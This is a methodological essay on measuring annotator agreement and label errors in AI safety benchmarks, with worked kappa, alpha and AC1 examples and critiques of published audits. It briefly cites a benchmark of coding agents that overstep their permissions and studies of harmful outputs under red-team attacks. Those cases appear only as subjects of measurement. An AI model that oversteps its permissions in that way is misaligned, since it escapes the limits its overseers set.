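Defenders of kappa think a low value is useful because it shows that the data hardly test the rare category. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compared LLM judges with human annotators. For one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, kappa was 0.85 on file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that agents rarely committed. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the prevalence paradox. But when violations are this rare, a kappa below zero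 probably means that the judge and the annotators did not flag any of the same violations. Low prevalence explains why a few misses could push kappa so low, but the judge and the annotators still disagreed on those cases.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects AI harms from social media comments, had two annotators check the output of each stage of its pipeline. Kappa fell to 0.000 where one annotator used only the common label, and the paper relies on AC1 and percent agreement to conclude that reliability was strong. In those cases, the data contain no evidence that two people would spot the same errors, though both annotators may well have been right about nearly everything.

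To see what actually changes with prevalence, hold the annotators fixed. Suppose two people each label 95% of outputs correctly, harmful and safe alike, and make their mistakes independently. Writing s for that accuracy and π for the prevalence, Gwet's equation for kappa becomes

κ = (2s − 1)²π(1 − π) / [(2s − 1)²π(1 − π) + s(1 − s)]

| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Specific agreement, harmful | "Harmful" labels that are correct |
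|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 68% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 16% |

The annotators are equally good in every row, so a low kappa doesn't prove bad work, as the critics say. But at a prevalence of 1%, five in six "harmful" labels are wrong, because even a low error rate on the many safe outputs produces more wrong "harmful" labels than correct ones. As harmful outputs become rarer and more of these labels are wrong, kappa falls and AC1 rises slightly.

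A safety benchmark's score counts the outputs labelled harmful, so a team needs an agreement measure that falls when those labels become unreliable. Kappa or alpha does this and seems the better choice, as long as nobody reads it as a grade for the annotators. AC1 can be reported alongside it as a sensitivity check but shouldn't replace it.

### Agreement per model and per harm category

A single coefficient for a whole dataset can hide low agreement on part of it. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested four models that accept text and images with 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Seventeen annotators rated the 2,904 responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written them. Alpha was 0.799 overall but 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses.

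The overall alpha is higher than the mean of the four models' alphas, which is about 0.71, because it pools responses from models that differ so much. Annotators can easily distinguish the worst model's harmful answers from the best model's refusals, and those easy contrasts increase the expected disagreement in the formula. A reader who wants to judge the quality of one model's labels needs that model's own alpha.

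Could rare harm alone explain Claude's low alpha? Suppose the annotators made mistakes equally often on every model. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the ratings as harmful or harmless and take the published harm rates as label frequencies. Disagreements would then be as frequent for each model as they were for GPT-4o, and alpha would change only through D_e:

| Model | Harm rate | Reported alpha | Alpha if annotators disagreed as often as on GPT-4o |
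|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.818 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.534 | 0.71 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.794 | 0.88 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.689 | 0.88 |

Prevalence would lower Claude's alpha to about 0.71, which accounts for roughly a third of the gap. But Van Doren and Ford also give harm rates from a statistical model, 6.7% for GPT-4o and 2.8% for Claude. With those rates, the predicted alpha is 0.58, which accounts for most of the gap. We can't tell from the published figures which prediction is closer, and agreement among five ratings doesn't behave exactly like agreement between two.

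Another part of the gap may have little to do with harm. Annotators also flagged outright refusals, and over half of the disagreements about Claude's responses were between "refusal" and "not at all harmful". Van Doren and Ford attribute the low alpha to these disagreements. Both ratings mean that nobody was harmed, so they could be merged. This would raise Claude's alpha if the original calculation counted them as different ratings.

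Pixtral's alpha is more worrying because the annotators actually disagreed more about its responses. Its harm rate is far from the extremes, so prevalence should have favoured a high alpha, but the alpha is well below the predicted 0.88. More than a fifth of the disagreements were at the harmful end of the scale.

Agreement can also differ between kinds of harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that most judges rated safety more consistently across languages for violence than for regulated advice. Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, had an alpha of 0.80 for violence and 0.46 for regulated advice. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking kappa for each category separately, because a good overall value can hide a poor value for one category.

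Long checklists can also inflate percent agreement. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, two annotators labelled a sentence using a list of 31 types of media bias. One chose two types and the other chose three, with none in common, yet they agreed on 26 of the 31 boxes (84%) because both had left those boxes empty. A safety team that asks annotators to tick every applicable harm can therefore raise its percent agreement by adding harms that never occur.

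### Severity scales

When annotators rate severity, plain kappa counts a 1 against a 2 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight w that grows with its distance on the scale:

κ_w = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × expected share)

With linear weights on a five-point scale, a one-step disagreement counts 1/4 and a four-step disagreement counts 1. With quadratic weights, a one-step disagreement counts only 1/16, so it takes sixteen of them to equal one four-step disagreement, rather than four. Alpha can also weight disagreements by their size, and AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

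The choice of weights affects the measured agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports agreement on the same counts as 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights. Readers therefore need to know which weights a paper used to calculate weighted kappa.

A weighted coefficient that gives every one-point disagreement the same weight may be wrong for safety. If a benchmark counts every rating of 2 or more as harmful, a disagreement between 1 and 2 changes the score, but one between 4 and 5 doesn't. A team that scores this way should choose its cut-off in advance, use it to label each output harmful or not harmful, and report the two-by-two table of those labels along with the weighted coefficient.

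### Words for numbers

Papers often describe kappa values in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands were arbitrary.

Kowalska and colleagues describe two examiners who judged from dogs' eyes whether the animals should breed. For the left eyes, they disagreed on 7 of 60 and kappa was 0.18, which is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Altman's. For the right eyes, they disagreed on 1 of 58 and kappa was 0.91, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Six more disagreements lowered kappa this much because so few eyes were bad enough to rule out breeding.

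The bands also ignore prevalence. In the example with two annotators who are each right 95% of the time, kappa falls from "almost perfect" to "slight" as harmful outputs become rarer, although the annotators' accuracy never changes. The bands were not meant for coefficients other than kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1. In the audit, a team that applied them anyway could raise its rating from "substantial" to "almost perfect" by switching from kappa to AC1, with the same labels.

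It is more useful to compare the disagreement with the differences the benchmark has to detect. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, the judge's harm rates for the seven models range from 1.5% to about 6.2%. An annotator who labels every model's outputs and finds 50% more harm than a colleague probably wouldn't change the models' order, but could easily push a model over a fixed threshold.

### What to print

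Klie and colleagues found that papers often report agreement without interpreting the values. Readers could interpret them for themselves if papers reported a few more numbers. For the audit, a complete statement might be: "Two annotators independently labelled 1,050 pairs. Both marked 93 as harmful, only the first marked another 68, only the second marked another 10, and neither marked the remaining 879. Specific agreement was 0.70 for harmful and 0.96 for safe, and kappa was 0.66. The annotators' harm rates were 15.3% and 9.8%."

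The four counts are the most important thing to report, because anyone can calculate every measure in this comparison from them. Kappa and alpha are both reasonable for two annotators and two labels, but alpha is easier to use with three or more annotators or missing data. Menzner and Leidner advise teams to choose a measure before they see the results, which is sensible when the measures calculated from a single table range from 0.66 to 0.90. Each figure should also have a confidence interval.

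If neither annotator marked anything harmful, kappa is undefined, while the adjusted kappa and AC1 are both a perfect 1. The team should report the counts and state that it did not test agreement on the harmful label.

It should print the same figures for each model and each harm category where it has enough harmful outputs. That condition is hard to meet. The audit covered 150 pairs from each of seven models, and even the annotator who found more harm marked only about 23 pairs per model as harmful on average.

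## How to draw and size the double-labelled subsample

An agreement figure describes only the items that two people labelled. To apply it to the rest of a benchmark, a team has to choose items that are neither easier nor harder to agree on than usual. It also has to double-label enough items, especially harmful ones, to make the figure reasonably precise.

### The protocol in order

1. Freeze the guidelines and give the version a number. If the rules change partway through, the two annotators may apply different ones, and agreement under the new rules doesn't describe labels made under the old ones.
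2. Draw items at random from the final dataset, after removing duplicates and unusable responses. A program should make the draw and save its settings, so that nobody can pick items that look easy.
3. Check that the draw covers every annotator, model, harm category and labelling period, and add random items where it is thin. Otherwise a careless annotator or a vague category can escape the check.
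4. Hide the first label from the second annotator, because a visible label pulls people towards it. Hide any LLM judge's label too.
5. Have both annotators record their labels before they discuss any item. Otherwise the more confident one may persuade the other, and the match will look like independent agreement.
6. Compute agreement from those labels before adjudication, and keep them.

The last step matters because the annotators' agreement with the final label is, by construction, higher than their agreement with each other. With only two labels to choose from, an adjudicator always sides with one of the annotators. If they disagree on 10 items in 100, their labels will match the final ones 95% of the time on average, regardless of which annotator is right.

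Many benchmarks have a fixed list of items before labelling begins. The team can then draw the subsample at the start and collect the second labels while the first annotator is still working. Keeping the draw secret prevents the first annotator from taking extra care over the items that somebody else will also label.

A subsample usually can't cover every combination of annotator, model, category and period. Four annotators, five models, ten categories and three months make 600 combinations, too many for a subsample of 500. The subsample only needs to cover each annotator, model, category and period separately. That may still require extra items, since an annotator who labelled 4% of the dataset will contribute only about 20 items to a random 500. If the team adds 30 more, it has to give that annotator's items less weight in the overall figure.

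If several people share the first labelling, they should also take turns as the second annotator. Otherwise, one person's strictness affects every comparison.

### Why a good pilot is not enough

Many projects measure agreement in a pilot and then switch to one annotator per item. A pilot is good for finding faults in the guidelines, but agreement in the pilot doesn't measure the quality of labels made later. The team has often rewritten the guidelines to settle the pilot's difficult items, and the annotators have just spent hours discussing those items. A few months later, the annotators may be tired, new people may have joined, or the responses may come from a model whose refusals are worded differently.

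A team that repeats the pilot until agreement looks good may also pass by chance. Suppose the annotators' true kappa is 0.66, each pilot has 100 items, and the team starts the main labelling once kappa reaches 0.8. Sampling error gives each pilot roughly a 12% chance of passing. Over five pilots, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 50%, even if the annotators never improve.

It is better to double-label batches regularly during annotation, as was done for the Finnish Paraphrase Corpus, a set of sentence pairs labelled by how closely they match in meaning. Most pairs have a label from one annotator, but two annotators labelled some batches independently. If agreement falls from one batch to the next, the team can find out why while there is still time to fix the problem.

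Kappa could easily differ by 0.3 between two batches of only 100 items through chance alone, so a fall from 0.75 to 0.50 might not reflect a real change in agreement. It makes sense to look at the disputed items as each batch comes in, but to pool several batches before drawing conclusions from kappa. If each batch is a random draw from its period, and the team weights the periods by size, the pooled result covers the whole dataset.

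### How many items

Klie and colleagues found that when papers measured agreement on a subset, the median subset had 200 items, and they found no confidence intervals. They advise using about 500 items. How precise that is depends on how often the annotators agree and how rare the harmful items are. An approximate 95% interval for kappa is

κ ± 1.96 × √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

where n is the number of items, and p_o and p_e are the same as in the formula for kappa. The square root is the standard error of percent agreement. Dividing it by 1 − p_e makes the interval wider when one label dominates, because chance agreement is then high.

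In the audit of 1,050 prompt-response pairs by Mishra and colleagues, the annotators agreed on about 93% and kappa was 0.66. The margin for percent agreement is only 1.6 percentage points. But p_e is 0.779, so dividing by 1 − p_e multiplies the margin by about 4.5 and gives ±0.07 for kappa. With the same agreement and the same mix of labels, other sample sizes would give these margins:

| Items labelled twice | Approximate 95% interval for kappa |
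|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 ± 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.66 ± 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.66 ± 0.10 |
| 1,050 | 0.66 ± 0.07 |
| 2,200 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |

With 100 items, a team can't tell whether kappa is nearer 0.45 or 0.85. Increasing the sample from 100 to 500 items narrows the interval a lot, but more than doubling it from 1,050 narrows the interval very little. Klie and colleagues' advice therefore seems a reasonable default for an overall figure, though not for separate figures for each harm category.

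The formula is approximate, and a bootstrap is safer when there are few disagreements. To bootstrap a subsample of 500 items, a program draws 500 items from it at random, allowing repeats, and calculates kappa. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *SalamahBench* used this method on 500 prompts and got an interval of 0.754 to 0.880 around a kappa of 0.820. The simple formula gives nearly the same interval, 0.755 to 0.885.

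Neither method works properly if it treats related items as independent. Suppose a subsample contains ten models' responses to each of 50 prompts. A prompt that confuses the annotators may confuse them ten times, so these 500 responses provide less information than 500 responses to different prompts. The bootstrap should therefore resample prompts, keeping all ten responses to each one together. *SalamahBench* does something similar for its harm rates, keeping the six language versions of each prompt together.

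The interval also includes only the uncertainty from sampling items, not from choosing annotators. Two other people might agree much less, and you can't find that out by having the same pair label more items.

### Too few harmful items

A large subsample can still contain very few items of the kind that matters. In another part of *SalamahBench*, two annotators recorded which variety of Arabic each of 1,440 responses used. They agreed 98.12% of the time, but kappa was 0.419, with an interval from 0.231 to 0.590, much wider than expected for so many items. Only 22 responses had a final label of regional dialect and the rest were labelled Modern Standard Arabic, so the kappa estimate depends on a few cases.

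A random subsample will also contain few harmful items when harm is rare. If 5% of a benchmark's items are harmful, 500 random items will include only about 25 harmful ones, usually between 15 and 35. If a second annotator disputes 5 of 25 "harmful" labels, the disputed share is 20%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

For a benchmark with a very strict threshold, the bigger difficulty is harm that the first annotator missed. The top grade in *AILuminate* allows 12 unsafe responses in 12,000. Suppose a second annotator relabels 500 responses that the first called safe and disputes none of them. By a common rule of thumb, the upper end of the 95% interval for the dispute rate is then 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.6%. That is up to 72 disputed labels in 12,000, six times what the grade allows. To get the upper end down to 12, the team would have to relabel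 3,000 responses with no disputes, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

### Sampling harmful and safe labels separately

A team can get more harmful items in the subsample by stratifying, which means dividing the dataset into groups and drawing a random sample from each. An obvious way to divide it is by the first annotator's labels. Suppose the first annotator labelled 500 of 10,000 items "harmful" and 9,500 "safe". The team draws 250 from each group, and a second annotator disputes 50 of the "harmful" labels and 5 of the "safe" ones.

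Half of these 500 items carry a "harmful" label, compared with 5% of the dataset, so the team needs to weight the items before pooling them. Each relabelled item also represents the items in its group that nobody relabelled. An item labelled "harmful" gets a weight of 500 / 250 = 2, and an item labelled "safe" gets 9,500 / 250 = 38.

| | In the subsample | Weighted to the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 200 | 400 |
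| First says harmful, second says safe | 50 | 100 |
| First says safe, second says harmful | 5 | 190 |
| Both say safe | 245 | 9,310 |
| Percent agreement | 89% | 97.1% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Specific agreement, harmful | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Weighting raises percent agreement and lowers kappa, and specific agreement on the harmful label falls most. The subsample contains five disputed "safe" labels and 50 disputed "harmful" ones, but the whole dataset contains an estimated 190 disputed "safe" labels and 100 disputed "harmful" ones. A team relying on the raw counts would probably focus on rechecking "harmful" labels, even though most of the disputes are among the "safe" ones. The second annotator's estimated harm rate is 5.9%, compared with the first annotator's 5%.

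These estimates are less certain than they look. Five disputes in 250 are compatible with a true share from about 0.9% to 4.6%, so the 190 could be anywhere from about 80 to 440. The weighted kappa has a margin of about ±0.12. A team that applied the simple formula to the unweighted subsample would get ±0.05 and be far too confident. (A bootstrap for this design should draw separately within each group and reapply the weights every time.)

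Stratifying mainly improves the estimate of how many "harmful" labels are disputed, reducing the margin on that share from 16 percentage points to 5. It does little for kappa, for which a plain random sample of 500 from the same dataset would give a margin of about ±0.14. If kappa is the main concern, a split of 100 "harmful" and 400 "safe" labels would be slightly better, with a margin of about ±0.11, because most of the uncertainty comes from the "safe" group.

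The team can run an LLM judge on the items labelled "safe" and sample more heavily from those it flags as harmful. If the judge is reasonably accurate, these will include many of the harmful items the first annotator missed. The team still has to relabel some of the unflagged items, because the judge and the annotator may have missed the same harm.

The second annotator shouldn't know how the team drew the sample. Someone who expects half of the items to be harmful may look harder for harm than usual, and someone who is used to 5% being harmful may doubt their judgment after twenty harmful responses in a row. Mixing the sample into the annotator's ordinary work reduces both risks.

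### What existing subsamples cover

*SalamahBench* follows much of the protocol for its prompts. Two native Arabic speakers with safety expertise labelled 500 randomly chosen prompts from a collection of 10,754, without seeing each other's decisions. They agreed on whether a prompt was harmful in 94.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.820. Based on this agreement, one of them labelled the other 10,254 prompts alone, under the same guidelines. The project needed 11,254 labels, 47.7% fewer than the 21,508 needed to label every prompt twice.

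Because the draw was random, the result is good evidence of how often these two people would have agreed on the rest of the prompts at that time. It can't show whether the remaining annotator was still applying the guidelines the same way 10,000 prompts later. Relabelling another 250 prompts from the later work would have tested this and added only about 2% to the number of labels.

Both annotators called 390 prompts harmful and they disagreed on 28, so both must have called the other 82 harmless. The paper doesn't say how many of the 28 each annotator called harmful, which a two-by-two table would have shown. That split matters for this design. If each called 14 of them harmful, the other annotator would have rejected about 3.5% of the prompts that the lone annotator kept as harmful. If one annotator called all 28 harmful, the figure is 6.7% if that annotator did the remaining work and zero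 if the other did.

The annotators also checked each prompt's harm category and agreed on 94.2% of 291 prompts (kappa 0.839). Both were reviewing a category already attached to the prompt, so this doesn't show that two people would independently choose the same one.

These figures apply only to prompts. For model outputs, *SalamahBench* has the separate set of 1,440 responses, all labelled twice. Agreement on whether a response was safe was 85.8%, lower than for prompts, and kappa was 0.714 (interval 0.677 to 0.750). The set evenly covers 12 categories and six language varieties, with 20 responses for each combination, and includes 480 responses from each of three models.

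But the team aimed to draw about half of these responses from those that at least one automatic safeguard had flagged as unsafe. Across all responses from the three models, the three safeguards' published flagging rates add up to an average of 17%, so at most 17% of those responses were flagged. The 85.8% agreement therefore describes a set with a much higher share of flagged responses than the models normally produce. Readers can't reweight it because the paper doesn't report agreement separately for flagged and unflagged responses.

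A smaller subsample gives a less precise estimate of agreement, even when the observed rate is similar. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for dangerous concepts inside models that refuse harmful requests. It turns a model's internal states into lists of words, and an automated judge rates how relevant each word is to the prompt. To check the ratings, people examined 700 prompt-word pairs, and two people coded 100 of those pairs. They agreed on 94.0%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 97%.

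If the 100 were a random draw, the result extends to the 600 pairs that only one person coded. Yang and colleagues state that the audit concerns relevance, so the result doesn't extend to the method's other judgment, which is whether a word expresses a harmful goal, a means of causing harm or something more innocent. The 94.0% also comes from a tolerance rule for ratings on an ordered scale. The method counts a word only if its relevance score is 3, so if the rule treats a 2 and a 3 as agreeing, the figure would not reflect disagreements about the one distinction that affects the results.

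*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) relies much more heavily on its human labels, because it uses them to argue that LLM judges do little better than chance on responses to adversarial attacks. The researchers labelled 2,370 of the 6,642 outputs themselves and paid outside annotators, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, to label the other 4,272. They then "manually reviewed" 90 of the outside assignments, found 95% agreement on whether an output was harmful, and concluded that the labels were reliable.

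It is unclear from that description whether the reviewers saw the existing labels and how they chose the 90 outputs. If they saw the labels, the 95% is an acceptance rate. If they labelled 90 randomly chosen outputs blind, it measures agreement and can be used as an estimate for all 4,272 outside labels, with an interval of roughly 88% to 98%. Either way, it doesn't test the 2,370 labels the researchers made themselves.

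The 90 assignments probably included only about 20 harmful outputs, assuming they had the same mix as the whole set. The paper counts 1,437 outputs as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. It gives these shares as 78% and 22%, but the percentages seem to be swapped, since the paper also reports fewer outputs at each higher level of harm.

Schwinn and colleagues also labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They say labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals, which is a fair reason in a study of false alarms. But neither their labels nor the check on them can show how people would label the unflagged outputs, or how many of those are harmful.

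The Chinese benchmark *Who Judges the Judges?* avoids that gap by inspecting some of every kind of case. Three language models first label each response. Experts then inspect a random 20% of the cases where all three models agree, 40% of those where two agree, and 80% of those where all three differ. The experts therefore check a larger share of the cases where mistakes are likely, while still seeing some errors the models share.

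Unequal rates need unequal weights, here 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The paper doesn't report how often the experts changed a label, but invented numbers show why the weights matter. Suppose there are 10,000 responses:

| Language models' labels | Responses | Inspected | Labels changed | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 8,000 | 1,600 | 32 | 160 |
| Two agree | 1,800 | 720 | 108 | 270 |
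| All three differ | 200 | 160 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,480 | 204 | 510 |

The experts changed 8.2% of the labels they inspected, but the weighted estimate for the whole dataset is 5.1%. They corrected 204 labels, which leaves about 306 in the benchmark that they would have changed, including 128 for responses on which all three models agreed.

The paper also doesn't report how often the experts agreed before they compared their decisions, which the benchmark's team could calculate using the same weights. If the team kept the experts' blind labels, it could still publish both results separately for each of the three groups without relabelling anything.

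## Whether agreement shows that the labels are correct, and what errors do to benchmark scores

A subsample with two independent labels shows how often two people agree, but not how often they are right. To estimate the share of wrong labels from agreement, a team has to assume something about how annotators make mistakes. The simplest assumptions are that each annotator mislabels the same share e of items, that every item is equally easy to get wrong, and that one annotator's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. With only two labels to choose from, the annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

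agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For the 94.4% agreement on prompts in *SalamahBench*, this is (1 − √0.888) / 2, or about 2.9%. (The equation has a second solution, 97.1%, because two people who are nearly always wrong also nearly always agree.)

Under these assumptions, both annotators mislabel the same item only about 8 times in 10,000, so almost every mistake shows up as a disagreement. The 2.9% estimate is therefore barely above 2.8%, the lowest average error rate that 5.6% disagreement allows.

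### Mistakes that annotators share

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's responses refuse to help with fraud but then end with a usable script, and both annotators think that a warning makes the script acceptable. They give all of these responses the same wrong label, so 5% of the labels are wrong but agreement doesn't fall. If each annotator also makes independent slips on 2.9% of all items, they still agree on 94.4%, and 7.6% of each annotator's labels are wrong. The formula would still give an error rate of 2.9%.

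Annotators can also make the same mistakes without misunderstanding anything, because some items are harder than others. If each annotator gets 25% of the hardest tenth of items wrong and 0.5% of the rest, the true error rate is just under 3% and the formula gives 2.4%, which is a fairly mild distortion. A misread rule is worse because it can hide any number of errors.

The two annotators may not be equally accurate. Agreement of 94.4% could mean that one is always right and the other is wrong 5.6% of the time. If one of them then labels the rest of the dataset alone, the team can't tell from the agreement figure whether it chose the more accurate one.

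Even a correct overall error rate can be misleading when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful, and each annotator independently misses 30% of those but makes no other mistakes. They agree on 97.9% of outputs, and only 1.5% of each annotator's labels are wrong, but each annotator has still labelled 30% of the harmful outputs as harmless.

### Auditing labels on which annotators agree

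Klie and colleagues strongly recommend inspecting a sample of the finished dataset and counting the wrong labels, though they found that the samples people use tend to be too small for sound conclusions.

For a safety benchmark, the inspector should be an expert who applies the written guidelines and has time to read every response in full. The audit should include items on which the annotators agreed, because adjudicators normally see only disagreements and so miss mistakes that both annotators made.

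In the example with the misread rule, both annotators are wrong on about 5% of the items they agree on. An expert who audits 200 of those items would find about ten errors. If the annotators' mistakes were independent, the expert would probably find none. At two minutes an item, the audit takes less than seven hours, and it tests the independence assumption that the 2.9% depends on.

The expert should choose a label before seeing the existing one and note which rule decided the case. It also helps if the expert comes from outside the team, because a project lead who gave the annotators an unwritten rule would apply it in the audit too.

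An audit can't settle cases on which the guidelines are silent and people legitimately differ over harm, since those cases have no correct label.

A team can reuse the audited items as test items with known answers. Klie and colleagues describe mixing such items into an annotator's ordinary work to measure that person's accuracy. This is especially useful when one annotator labels thousands of items alone.

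### Estimating errors from three or more labels

If several people label the same items, a team can estimate each person's error rate without an answer key. For annotators A and B with different error rates, the agreement formula becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e_A)(1 − 2e_B)

The agreement rate between A and B gives one equation with two unknowns, their error rates. A third annotator, C, adds one unknown but two equations. Suppose A and B agree on 94% of items, A and C on 90%, and B and C on 88%. The only plausible error rates that fit are 1.9% for A, 4.3% for B and 8.4% for C.

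This shortcut assumes that annotators make mistakes equally often on harmful and safe items. Dawid and Skene's more general model, published in 1979, gives each annotator one rate for missing harm and another for false alarms. A program starts with the majority vote as a provisional label for each item and estimates each annotator's two error rates against it. It then recalculates the probability that each item is harmful, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

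Two annotators are too few for this, because the model would have five unknowns (the share of harmful items and two error rates per annotator) and a two-by-two table supplies only three independent numbers. With three annotators there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, so the model can fit the data, but no numbers are left over to test its assumptions.

The model also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently among items with the same correct label. If all three misread a rule in the same way, the model will treat their shared answer as correct and estimate that all three are accurate. The method is good for finding a weak annotator, but it doesn't replace an audit. Klie and colleagues found only three datasets whose creators reported combining labels with a probabilistic method like this one, while most used a majority vote.

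### What relabelling has found

TACRED is a widely used dataset for relation extraction, which means identifying how two things named in a sentence are related, such as a person and an employer. Its builders checked 300 items and estimated that about 6.7% of the labels were wrong. In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had crowdworkers relabel the whole dataset with an improved procedure and concluded that 23.9% of the labels were wrong.

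Chance in sampling can't explain the gap, since 20 errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 10%. The two checks must have differed in how many errors they caught or in what they counted as an error. If the first team's method missed most of the errors, a larger sample would not have helped much.

The wrong labels made models look worse than they were. After Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig corrected labels in the test set for *TACRED Revisited* (2020), the average F1 rose from 62.1 to 70.1. F1 combines the share of a model's reported relations that are right with the share of real relations it finds. More than half of the examples they selected needed relabelling, but they had chosen ones that models struggled with. Stoica and colleagues also found higher scores on their relabelled data, but the improvement varied between models, so readers couldn't have corrected the old scores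 by adding the same number of points to each.

WildGuardMix is a collection of prompts and responses for training and testing safety filters. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had six students label 1,275 of its prompts without seeing the original labels. The students' labels matched the originals for 72.5% of the prompts. Another 15.2% went from safe to harmful, and 12.3% went from harmful to safe. Because most of these changes cancelled out, the share labelled harmful rose by only 2.9 percentage points.

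The 27.5% disagreement does not show that 27.5% of WildGuardMix's labels are wrong. The researchers chose prompts for which automatic classifiers gave uncertain results, and about 70% were adversarial, meaning that the writer had disguised the request. The students also disagreed with one another. On prompts that more than one of them labelled, their kappa was 0.55, which corresponds to roughly 78% agreement if they used both labels about equally often. The original labels therefore differed from the students' only slightly more than the students' labels differed among themselves. Even if every matching label is correct, the error rate of the original labels on these prompts could be anywhere from zero to 27.5%.

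Ferrao and colleagues offer some evidence that the new labels are better. A filter trained on them had an average F1 of 0.811, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the original labels. The difference is small, given that the 95% intervals for two other filters in the same paper extend about 0.012 either side.

### Who checks the benchmark, and which items

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) makes a stronger claim about wrong labels. The developer of HaloGuard, a filter that judges whether prompts are harmful, reviewed 1,420 cases in which the filter's verdict differed from a benchmark's label. It concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the filter in 648, and left 41 unresolved. It judged the label wrong for 77% of the prompts that were labelled harmful but passed by the filter, and for only 3% of those that were labelled safe but flagged. These percentages imply that about 715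 of the 731 supposed mislabels were prompts labelled harmful. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's rate of missed harm from 9.5% to 3.1%.

Some of these verdicts are easy to accept, such as the one that a benchmark was wrong to label a request for a joke about men as harmful. Others are more debatable. For example, the developer considers a question in Spanish about how to "stalk" a Facebook photo safe because the photo is public.

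The developer benefits from finding that its filter was right. It also judged the cases by its own written policy, and a label can be correct under a benchmark's guidelines but wrong under that policy. The paper attributes the one-sided result to benchmark annotators labelling too many borderline prompts harmful. But a more permissive developer policy would produce the same result even if every label followed its benchmark's guidelines.

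The review also covered only the filter's failures, so correcting labels could raise its score but not lower it, as wrong labels among the apparent successes would have done. The paper calls its corrected figures conservative because they still count unreviewed failures as failures, but that doesn't make up for the unchecked successes. Some of the filter's training data came from WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, which also supplied some of the benchmarks. The paper states that these sources didn't set the filter's rules, but the filter could still share some of their mistakes.

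A fairer check would use a random sample of all the prompts, with the filter's successes and failures mixed together. People outside the company would label the prompts under each benchmark's own guidelines, without seeing the filter's verdict or the existing label.

### What errors do to a harm rate

Suppose annotators miss a share m of harmful outputs and wrongly call a share f of safe ones harmful. Then

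measured harm rate = true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × f

With m at 20% and f at 3%, the measured rates are:

| True harm rate | Measured harm rate | "Harmful" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 79% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 42% |
| 13% | 13.0% | 20% |
| 30% | 26.1% | 8% |

A model with a true rate of 5% produces harmful outputs five times as often as one with a true rate of 1%, but its measured rate is less than twice as high. Most of the distortion comes from the 3% of safe outputs mislabelled as harmful, because most outputs are safe. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 13%, so the labels overstate harm below that rate and understate it above.

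Label errors affect grades based on fixed thresholds most. With these error rates, a model that never produced a harmful response would still have about 360 of 12,000 responses labelled harmful, while the top grade in *AILuminate* allows only 12.

If m and f are the same for every model, these errors shrink the differences between models but leave their order unchanged. But m and f may well differ between models. For example, annotators could wrongly flag a model that explains its refusals at length more often than one that refuses in a sentence. Suppose annotators miss 20% of the harmful outputs from both model X and model Y, but wrongly flag 4% of the safe outputs from X and 1% of those from Y. If the true harm rates are 2% for X and 4% for Y, the measured rates are 5.5% and 4.2%, so X looks worse although its true harm rate is half of Y's.

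### Random errors and their limits

Researchers sometimes argue that label errors only make differences harder to detect, so a difference that still appears must be real. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) shows when this argument holds. It audits benchmarks in which a model sees a photograph and a request, and must decide whether the request is safe in that scene. For example, a user asks about camera settings for photographing trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track.

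One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave the unsafe scene a higher risk score in 88.0% of 600 such pairs but labelled only 69.8% of the scenes correctly, a gap of 18.2 percentage points. If the benchmark's builders had swapped the two labels at random in a share ε of the pairs, each swapped pair would subtract from the gap what it should have added, so the expected gap would be the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Random swaps therefore shrink the gap and can't have created it. For example, with 5% of pairs swapped, a true gap of 20.2 points would shrink to an expected 18.2.

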